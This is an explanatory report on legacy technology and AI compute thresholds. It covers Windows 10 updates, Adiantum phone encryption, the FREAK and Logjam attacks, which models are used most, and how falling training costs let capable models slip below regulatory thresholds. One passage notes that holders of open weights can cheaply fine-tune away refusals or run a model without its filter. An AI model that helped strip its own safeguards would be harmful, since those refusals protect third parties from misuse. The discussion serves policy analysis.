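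### Windows 10 after October 2025

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, when the web analytics firm StatCounter put its share at about 40 per cent of Windows computers. Many of those machines could not officially move to Windows 11, which requires a security chip called a TPM 2.0 and, in most cases, a processor from about 2018 or later. As with Vista, a higher security standard for the new system left many people on the old one. It also raised the cost of upgrading, since some owners had to buy a new computer. Stavins describes the same effect for cars and power plants.

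The offers of extended updates were much broader than for XP. Under the terms that Microsoft announced before support ended, home users could get security updates until 13 October 2026 for $30, or for nothing if they backed up their settings to a Microsoft account. Users in the European Economic Area did not have to make the backup. Businesses could buy up to three years of updates, to October 2028, at a price that doubles each year:

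$61 + $122 + $244 = $427 per computer

A business that joined at the start was in its second year in December 2026, paying $122 per computer. The rising price gives the business a reason to replace its computers, and the updates protect them until it does. For a household, even a small charge or an extra step can leave a computer without updates. WannaCry showed how many Windows 7 users had failed to install a free patch.

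### Encryption on cheap Android phones

Storage encryption scrambles the data on a phone so that a thief cannot read it without the key. In October 2015, Google began to require encryption by default on most new devices with Android 6.0, but exempted those that ran the standard cipher too slowly. The Register (2015) gives the threshold as 50 MiB (about 52 million bytes) per second and notes that devices with limited memory were also exempt.

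The standard cipher, AES, scrambles data in 16-byte blocks, putting each block through many rounds of substitution and mixing. More expensive phones have processors with special instructions for this work. The ARM Cortex-A7, common in cheap phones and smartwatches, does not have them, so it has to build each round from many simpler operations. *Introducing Adiantum* (Crowley and Biggers, 2019), a post by two Google engineers, explains that apps on such a device would have taken much longer to open with AES.

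The encryption exemption mostly affected people with less money. It applied to entry-level phones sold mainly in developing countries, as well as some watches and televisions. Unlike the exemption for small developers in AI laws, it was not based on lower risk, since a thief can read an unencrypted phone whatever its price.

Web browsers had already solved the speed problem for data in transit with a cipher called ChaCha20. It uses only addition, rotation and a simple bitwise operation (XOR), which every processor can do quickly. But the web version adds extra data to each message, such as a tag for detecting changes. A phone stores data in sectors, usually of 4,096 bytes, and an encrypted sector must be the same size as the original. If it were longer, a single write could affect two sectors. In slides for a 2019 talk, Crowley and Biggers say this would halve both the speed and the lifetime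 of the storage.

Google first considered Speck, a fast cipher from the US National Security Agency. LWN's *Adiantum* (2019), a report by a Linux news site, says that the company gave it up because of opposition to the agency's involvement. Crowley and Biggers then designed Adiantum, which encrypts a sector without making it longer:

1. It divides the sector into a large part of 4,080 bytes and a small part of 16 bytes.
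2. It calculates a hash of the large part, a short number that depends on all of its contents and on the sector's position, and adds this to the small part.
3. It encrypts the small part with AES.
4. It uses the result as the starting value for ChaCha, which produces a stream of random-looking data, and combines this stream with the large part.
5. It hashes the new large part and subtracts the result from the encrypted small part.

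To decrypt the sector, the phone reverses these steps. Adiantum saves time by running AES, which is slow, on only one 16-byte block, while the usual AES method runs it on all 256 blocks of the sector.

Crowley and Biggers (2018), in *Adiantum*, the technical paper, measured the speed of several methods on a Cortex-A7 at 1.19 GHz, or 1.19 billion cycles per second. Dividing the clock speed by the number of cycles per byte gives the speed in bytes:

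AES-256: 1.19 × 10^9 ÷ 58.6 ≈ 20 million bytes per second

Adiantum: 1.19 × 10^9 ÷ 10.6 ≈ 112 million bytes per second

| Method | Cycles per byte to decrypt | Million bytes per second | Time to decrypt a 50 MB app |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256 | 58.6 | 20 | 2.5 seconds |
| AES-128 (shorter key) | 42.7 | 28 | 1.8 seconds |
| Speck | 15.8 | 75 | 0.7 seconds |
| Adiantum with 20-round ChaCha | 14.7 | 81 | 0.6 seconds |
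| Adiantum as released | 10.6 | 112 | 0.4 seconds |

Both versions of AES run well below Google's threshold of 52 million bytes per second, and Adiantum runs at more than twice the threshold. ChaCha accounts for 7.1 of Adiantum's 10.6 cycles, and the faster of its two hash functions, which runs over the data twice, takes another 2.6.

Some of the gain came from using 12 rounds of ChaCha instead of the usual 20. This makes the cipher easier to attack in principle, but the best known attack, which dates from 2008, breaks only 7. Crowley and Biggers argue that this leaves a proportionally larger security margin than that of AES-256. They also proved that Adiantum is secure if its two ciphers are. In one respect it is stronger than the AES method it replaces, because changing one bit of the original data changes the whole encrypted sector instead of a single 16-byte block.

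With a fast method available, Google could end the exemption. In May 2019, Mayrhofer and Xin (2019) announced that all devices launching with the next version, Android 10, including televisions and cars, would have to encrypt user data "with no exceptions". The exemption had lasted about four years. Google still distinguishes between fast and slow devices, but the distinction now determines which encryption method they use. Under Google's rules for Android 12, devices with AES instructions must use AES, and only devices without them may use Adiantum.

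The change did not apply to phones already on sale. The Android 12 rules allow a device to keep following the encryption rules of the version it launched with, so a cheap phone from 2018 could stay unencrypted for as long as its owner used it. This is a form of grandfathering, although people replace phones much sooner than they replace coal boilers.

### Export-grade encryption

Like the speed limits on computers, American controls on encryption in the 1990s aimed to keep strong technology from foreign adversaries. Companies could export web software only if its encryption was weak enough to break. To agree on a secret key, a browser and a server could use a number of at most 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. Designers of the web's security protocols built in this "export-grade" option so that foreign browsers could connect to American servers.

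The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers kept the option for compatibility with old software. This seemed harmless because up-to-date browsers never requested it. Two studies in 2015 showed that an attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server could still make them use it.

The first attack, FREAK, became public in March 2015. It relied on programming errors in several widely used browsers and security libraries, which accepted a weak key they had not requested. Scans at the time found that about 37 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply such a key. Logjam followed in May and affected Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on keys. The flaw was in the protocol itself, so even software that followed it correctly was vulnerable.

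*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the Logjam study (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015), found the weak option on 8.4 per cent of popular secure websites and 14.8 per cent of servers for one common email protocol. A later version of the paper (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of popular sites scanned in March 2015 at 539,000, so about 45,000 had the option. Among all web servers with trusted certificates, the share was 3.4 per cent.

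Many servers also still used their default settings. Diffie-Hellman requires a large prime number, and 92 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of just two. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break a single connection that used it in about 70 seconds. Because the default primes were so common, an attacker could reuse the week's work against tens of thousands of sites, which made worthwhile an effort that one obscure server would hardly have justified.

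Browser makers responded by rejecting short keys, and the researchers advised website operators to turn off the export option. According to Threatpost, the share of servers that supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman later fell to about 1 per cent. The scans may have counted different groups of servers, but support clearly declined. Bhargavan, who worked on both studies, warned in a talk that obsolete cryptography can cause problems decades later.

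Removing the weakest option still left some connections vulnerable. The Logjam researchers estimated that a government could also break the 1,024-bit primes then in ordinary use. Breaking the most common one would have let it read traffic to 18 per cent of popular secure websites. They recommended 2,048 bits, and the minimum had to keep rising as computers improved.

### Which remedies suit AI models

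These companies used three kinds of remedy: they supported old products for longer, adopted a safeguard that all their products could use, or removed the weak option. How well each would work for an AI model depends mainly on whether the developer keeps control of the model or releases its weights.

| Remedy | Software example | Model available only through the developer's service | Open-weight model |
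|---|---|---|---|
| Extend support | Windows 10 updates | The developer can improve the filters around an old model | The developer can publish a safer version, but users need not adopt it |
| Make the safeguard cheaper | Adiantum | The developer can add it to small models as well | It helps users who want it, but others can remove it |
| Remove the weak option | Browsers reject short keys | The developer can withdraw the model | The developer cannot recall copies, though hosting companies can stop offering it |

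Extended support works better for a model that runs on the developer's own computers than it did for Windows, because users don't have to install anything and a new filter protects all of them at once. Keeping the old model safe takes staff and computing power, so a developer may prefer to retire it. Retirement would be difficult for a business that has built a product around the model and tested it thoroughly, for the same reason that hospitals kept old versions of Windows.

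Cheaper safeguards are the most promising remedy for small models. Many providers choose small models to save money, so they are unlikely to accept a safety check that costs nearly as much as the answer. These costs can fall quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in early 2025 that filters against questions about weapons of mass destruction added about 24 per cent to the computing cost of running a model. A year later it reported a redesigned system that added about 1 per cent. As with Adiantum, most of the saving came from a new design rather than faster hardware. A cost of 1 per cent makes it much harder to argue that a baseline duty for all AI developers would be too expensive.

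The comparison with Adiantum is limited because encryption protects a phone's owner, who has no reason to turn it off, while a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack protects other people from the user, who may want to remove it. A user who has the model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away at little cost or run the model without the filter. A lightweight safeguard would still help a bank or a school that runs an open-weight model and wants to protect its own customers.

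After an open-weight release, the developer also cannot force an update. The developer is in a weaker position than Microsoft was with Windows 7, because it usually doesn't know who has a copy and cannot send a patch to the machines that run the model. Users may have good reasons to keep the original, such as privacy or a need for consistent results.

The weak option can still become less common. Four companies made the main web browsers in 2015, and by refusing short keys they protected their users without waiting for tens of thousands of website operators to act. Cloud providers and sites that distribute models could similarly refuse to host a model with a known serious flaw. This would reduce ordinary use of the model, since many businesses rent access to open-weight models instead of running them themselves. It would do little against an attacker who already has a copy, because a person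 can run a downloaded model alone, whereas a connection to a website requires both sides to agree on a method.

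## Which AI models are used most

No public source counts all use of AI models. Companies know how many people use their own products but publish only occasional figures, and nobody can observe how an open-weight model is used after someone downloads it. The available data cover downloads, tokens, users and spending, and the most used models differ depending on the measure. Small models far below the compute thresholds account for most downloads, while most spending goes to closed models, which customers can reach only through a company's service.

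### Downloads

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, publishes download counts. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on the site and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75 per cent of downloads. A model of that size is very unlikely to reach the EU threshold. With 10 billion parameters, it would have to train on:

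10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 170 trillion tokens, more than four times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3, a popular family of Chinese models.

Many of the most downloaded models are also old. Lambert and Brand list the top ten in each of seven size classes as of May 2026. Of these 70 models, 55 were more than a year old, and together they had about 80 per cent of the group's downloads. But these are lifetime totals, which favour models that have been available longer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that outdated software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M when its developers test their code. The paper's main figures therefore count a download only if the model was less than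 a year old at the time.

Longpre and colleagues included models of every kind, including image classifiers. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters. The mean was about 20 billion, because a few users download very large models. Even if the median model had trained on as many tokens as Qwen3, its training would have taken less than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model. Many models of this size only sort or search text and images, so their absence from a safety tier is not a concern.

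Downloads are a poor measure of use because they can overstate or understate it. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including automated tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. A company that downloads a large model once and uses it to serve millions of customers may count as a single download. The figures therefore probably exaggerate the role of small models.

### Tokens and spending

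OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies, counts the tokens in both the request and the answer. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. Six of the nine most used models came from China and handled 111 trillion tokens. The other three handled 19 trillion. Chen (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, names them as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, handled 65 trillion, or 31 per cent of the platform's total.

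Old models lose share much faster on OpenRouter than in the download totals. Lambert and Brand looked at the ten leading open-weight models on the platform each month. Meta's Llama models had 37 per cent of that group's tokens in January 2025 and none by August. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was still the third most downloaded model in the May 2026 lists.

American models do much better when use is measured by spending. Liu reports that Anthropic's Claude models lead in most types of task. In the largest, writing code to implement software, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 per cent of the money and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 received 5 per cent. A cheaper model can process more tokens and still bring in less money. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that customers paid an average of $1.96 per million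 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $0.39 for a version of DeepSeek V3. At those prices, DeepSeek would have to process about five times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue.

OpenRouter shows only part of the market. It misses requests that go directly to a developer or through a cloud company, models on private servers, and consumer apps. Longpre and colleagues consider it less reliable than download data, because its user base is limited and its figures favour models that developers cannot easily reach elsewhere. Aubakirova and colleagues, who include OpenRouter employees, acknowledge that it also understates the use of small models, which people often run on their own machines.

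Survey data suggest that large companies use open-weight models less than OpenRouter's customers do. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated from a survey in late 2025 that open-weight models handled 11 per cent of American companies' language-model work, down from 19 per cent a year earlier. On OpenRouter their share was about a third at the time. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models, so it has an interest in the result. But Longpre and colleagues cite other research that similarly found that closed models had 80 per cent of use and 95 per cent of revenue.

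### The models behind chatbots and search

Most people who use AI never choose a model. The company that runs the product chooses it and can change it overnight. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Google said in July 2025 that the AI summaries in its search engine reached more than 2 billion people a month. Hardly any of this use appears in the data from Hugging Face or OpenRouter.

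The default is often not the company's most capable model. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models, then the company's strongest, on a given day. The figure rose to 7 per cent after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to reasoning automatically when a question seemed to need it. In December 2025 Google made Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper version of its leading model, the default in its Gemini app.

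These disclosures give user numbers for products but not for individual models, and neither company publishes how much compute it used to train its default model. California does not require transparency reports to state training compute, and in the EU companies report it to regulators rather than the public.

### Chinese open-weight models

Estimates of Chinese models' share of AI use range from 13 to 56 per cent, mainly because the sources count different things. The table includes a figure from a November 2026 congressional investigation, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises.

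| Source | What it counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| House committee chairs | Downloads on the leading open-model site over about a year | 41% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of new models of all kinds, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | OpenRouter tokens, open-weight models only, year to November 2025 | 13% on average |
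| Liu | OpenRouter tokens, one week in November 2026 | At least 53% |

The 17 per cent looks low partly because Longpre and colleagues put independent developers and international online groups in separate categories, which together accounted for more than half of the downloads. The American share in the same count was 16 per cent. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew almost thirtyfold in the year between its two figures.

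The best evidence of how companies use these models comes from a report by two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who obtained documents and briefings from three American companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the report on 20 November. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

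The delivery company DoorDash told the chairs that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer identified the original model, so Cursor's customers could have been using a Chinese model without knowing it. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so their use of Chinese models doesn't appear in the developers' revenue.

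The chairs make 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them, including:

- an American programme to build open-weight models;
- a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure;
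- systematic testing of Chinese models.

Garbarino and Moolenaar want to reduce American dependence on China and help American developers compete. They compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The chairs did not choose their three companies at random, so these are useful examples but cannot show how common the practice is. The company records are stronger evidence than the chairs' predictions of lasting dependence, because DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

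Their proposed ban would depend on a model's country of origin instead of its training compute. It would cover many models that the state frontier laws leave out, but only Chinese ones. If a federal contractor replaced a small Qwen model with an American one of the same size, the new model would be just as far below the compute thresholds, and its developer would have no top-tier duties either.

### Why people use models behind the frontier

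Cost is the reason companies give most often. The chairs' April letter to Airbnb, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that Qwen is "fast and cheap". Small models are faster because each token takes less calculation, and a customer waiting for an answer about a booking may care more about a two-second delay than about the model's skill at mathematics.

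Aubakirova and colleagues found a surprisingly weak link between price and use, however. Across the models on OpenRouter, those priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. Expensive models are usually better, and their higher quality encourages use while their higher price discourages it, so the weak link doesn't show that customers ignore price.

Some users also want to run a model on their own computers, for privacy or to work offline. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, can reduce this to about 4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Longpre and colleagues found that quantised models made up 12 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2024.

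Once a model is part of a larger system, replacing it takes work. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model, because its engineers had built other software around it. Aubakirova and colleagues found signs that OpenRouter users also become attached to particular models. Of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, about 40 per cent were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. They think these early users had found the first model that could do a particular job and then built their work around it. But early users may be more committed anyway, so the data do not prove that they stayed because switching was difficult.

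People can become attached to a model for personal reasons too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the previous default, from ChatGPT the same day. Many users objected. Some had built their work around how GPT-4o behaved, while others missed its warm manner and described losing a friend. OpenAI responded within days by bringing the model back for paying subscribers.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and on 13 February it permanently removed the model from ChatGPT, despite renewed protests. Applied to all 800 million weekly users, that percentage would be 800,000 people, but the true number was probably lower because fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day. The percentage understates demand, however, because free users could no longer select the model.

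GPT-4o's decline shows how much an old model's survival depends on whether the company keeps it as the default. In six months it went from the default to the choice of a tiny minority, although its supporters were unusually devoted. The EU's grace period for older models runs until August 2027, so GPT-4o left ChatGPT about a year and a half before the duties would have applied to it. Open-weight models can stay in use indefinitely because their developers cannot recall copies.

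### Popular models and the thresholds

The next table starts with the five most downloaded models in Lambert and Brand's lists and adds others that are larger or popular by another measure. The downloads are lifetime totals to May 2026. Most of the compute figures come from the usual formula, applied to the numbers of parameters and tokens that developers have published. OpenAI instead reported that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that gives:

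(2.1 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Evidence of use | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 207 million downloads | About 4 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 175 million downloads | 1.7 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 152 million downloads | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 134 million downloads | 8.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
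| Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million downloads | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68 million downloads | About 3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38 million downloads | About 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 million downloads | Slightly over 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21 million downloads | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT's default until August 2025 | About 4 × 10^25, a rough estimate by Epoch AI | Probably | Probably not |
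| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 65 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Luna | In OpenRouter's top nine | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | In OpenRouter's top nine; first in spending on coding | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |

Whichever law applies, most downloads are of models it does not cover. Among Lambert and Brand's 70 models, only two, both versions of Llama 3.1 405B, have published training compute above the EU threshold, and they received about 1 per cent of the downloads. Two versions of the French model Mistral Large may also be above it, but the developer has not published the size of the training data. Including them would raise the share to about 1.5 per cent.

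Whether models outside the top tier handle most tokens depends on the threshold. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 46 billion active parameters to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 460 billion to reach the American laws' threshold of 10^26. DeepSeek V3 had 37 billion. The newer DeepSeek and other "Flash" models could therefore be on either side of the EU threshold, but a model with 460 billion active parameters would be too expensive to run at their prices. Unless these models had an enormous amount of additional training, models outside the American laws' top tier probably handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter. Nobody has comparable figures for the much larger traffic that goes directly to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

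Closed models in chatbots and search have by far the most users, but frontier laws do not necessarily cover them. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, ChatGPT ran mainly on a model below 10^26 FLOP for more than a year while it was the world's most popular chatbot. Today's state laws would not have covered that model, but the EU's top tier would have. The current default models may be larger, or they may be small models distilled from large ones.

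Covered models have their largest share when use is measured by spending, because customers pay the most for the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models are the most likely to exceed both thresholds, though the companies have not published the figures that would confirm it. Spending also understates the use of open-weight models more than any other measure does, since a company can use one to serve millions of customers, as Airbnb did, without paying its developer.

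## How capable models below the thresholds are

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. Anthropic partly disclosed its own on 4 December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. These models included some that had advanced the state of the art, so some of the most capable models of 2026 were apparently below the threshold in the American state laws.

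*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on text. The state laws also count those stages.

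McCandlish did not give totals for individual models or name the ones above 10^26, which may be the strongest. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models exceeded the threshold, that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several earlier Opus models did not. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, so even a careful outside estimate may have been too high by a factor of three or more.

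Four days before McCandlish's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his figure for leading models as roughly 10^27. Both men could be right, since Sacks was describing the whole industry's leading models and McCandlish was describing most of Anthropic's models. Both also had a position to defend, since Sacks opposed the lower threshold and Anthropic supports it. McCandlish's statement is the better evidence about Claude, because Anthropic has the records and he said that disclosing them hurt the company competitively. It does not cover models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

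### How fast the compute requirement falls

Epoch AI's estimates also include strong models trained with modest compute. The table groups models with similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
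| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 (139.5–148.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 (139.2–148.2) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |

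Six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, did about as well with 86 times less compute. But Qwen3-235B, released the same month as Grok 4, came within two points of it with about a hundredth of the compute, so the 86-fold difference doesn't measure how much more efficient training became in those six months. Some developers have better data and methods than others, and an estimate of progress has to separate these differences from improvement over time.

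Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho from February 2026, describes two methods. Researchers can choose a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it fell across models, or they can fit a statistical model in which capability depends on both compute and date.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the best-known estimate, applied the statistical method to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same rate using the prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

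Estimates based on newer models are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, applied the first method to models from 2023 to 2025. It tracked the models that had reached each score with the least compute so far. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold. The paper's overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

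These ranges are wide because the data are poor. Companies rarely publish their compute, and tests become too easy after a year or two, so each line may depend on a handful of models. In one case the method gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year. The statistical models assume that every developer is equally efficient at a given date. Ho accepts a critic's point that this assumption could have made one of his estimates up to nine times too high. Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, which exaggerates progress.

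Evidence from 2026 suggests that the rate has not slowed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models. They found that since early 2026 the models' error in predicting a fixed sample of code had fallen about seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of this. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a fixed level of AI performance also fell, by about 47 per cent a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper chips.

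### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with *C* FLOP, and the compute it requires falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the requirement is *C* ÷ *g*^*t*. It reaches a threshold *T* when:

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *T*) ÷ ln(*g*)

For a capability that first needs 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 and a threefold yearly fall, this gives:

ln(10) ÷ ln(3) = 2.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 2.1 years

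| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 2.1 (0.6 to 5.7) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.6 to 3.3) |
| MIRI, forecast made in December 2025 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 0.8 (0.4 to 3.3) |

If *g*, the factor by which the requirement falls each year, is 10 rather than 3, the capability drops below the EU threshold in half the time. If the requirement only halves each year, regulators have more than three years before that happens.

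How long a threshold covers a capability depends on how far above the threshold the capability starts. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, a capability that first needs 10^27 FLOP takes a year to drop below the American threshold and two years to drop below the European one. A capability that first needs 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP drops below the American threshold in about two months. A threshold set just below the most advanced models therefore covers their capabilities only briefly.

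The formula treats *g* as the same for every capability and every size of model, which is doubtful. In experiments Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements help more at larger scales, part of the measured progress comes from making training runs larger, and a threshold would become outdated more slowly if runs stopped growing. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and Ho thinks better data explain much of the progress.

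The result is also a date for the most efficient developers. A less skilled one would need more compute, or more time.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Open-weight models offer a more direct measure. Epoch AI estimates that leading open-weight models released between November 2025 and January 2026 were trained with 4.2 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Their lag behind the best closed models therefore shows roughly how long an ability took to reach models outside every top tier. There are no such estimates for the newest open-weight models, which may be larger.

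Researchers measure an open model's lag by finding when a closed model first scored as well. Most of the results below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

| What researchers compared | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
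| General ability, open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 ECI points |
| Cyber ability, open-weight and closed models | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability, open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Checking furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| General ability, models that run on a consumer graphics card | Epoch AI, August 2025 | A year or less |

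AISI's result is a range because it used two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as a four-month-old Claude model on short tasks. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a seven-month-old one. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The narrower gap may not last, since Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range, although the two groups used different tests.

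An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on the index used, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how long ago the frontier was at the level open models have reached now, and they could take more or less time than that to make the next jump. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

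Companies also have unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a chart Anthropic published in December that includes internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Open models are further behind the models inside the companies than the table suggests.

### Raising ability without passing the threshold

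Distillation helps smaller developers catch up. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A developer that would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model from scratch might then need only 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold. Ho cites DistilBERT as an early example. It kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute.

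Distillation normally requires a larger model that already has the ability, so it spreads abilities more than it creates them. But the larger model may also be below the threshold, a case that Pistillo and Villalobos found the AI Act did not clearly address. The developer may also never have released the larger model, in which case the small model could give the public its first access to the ability.

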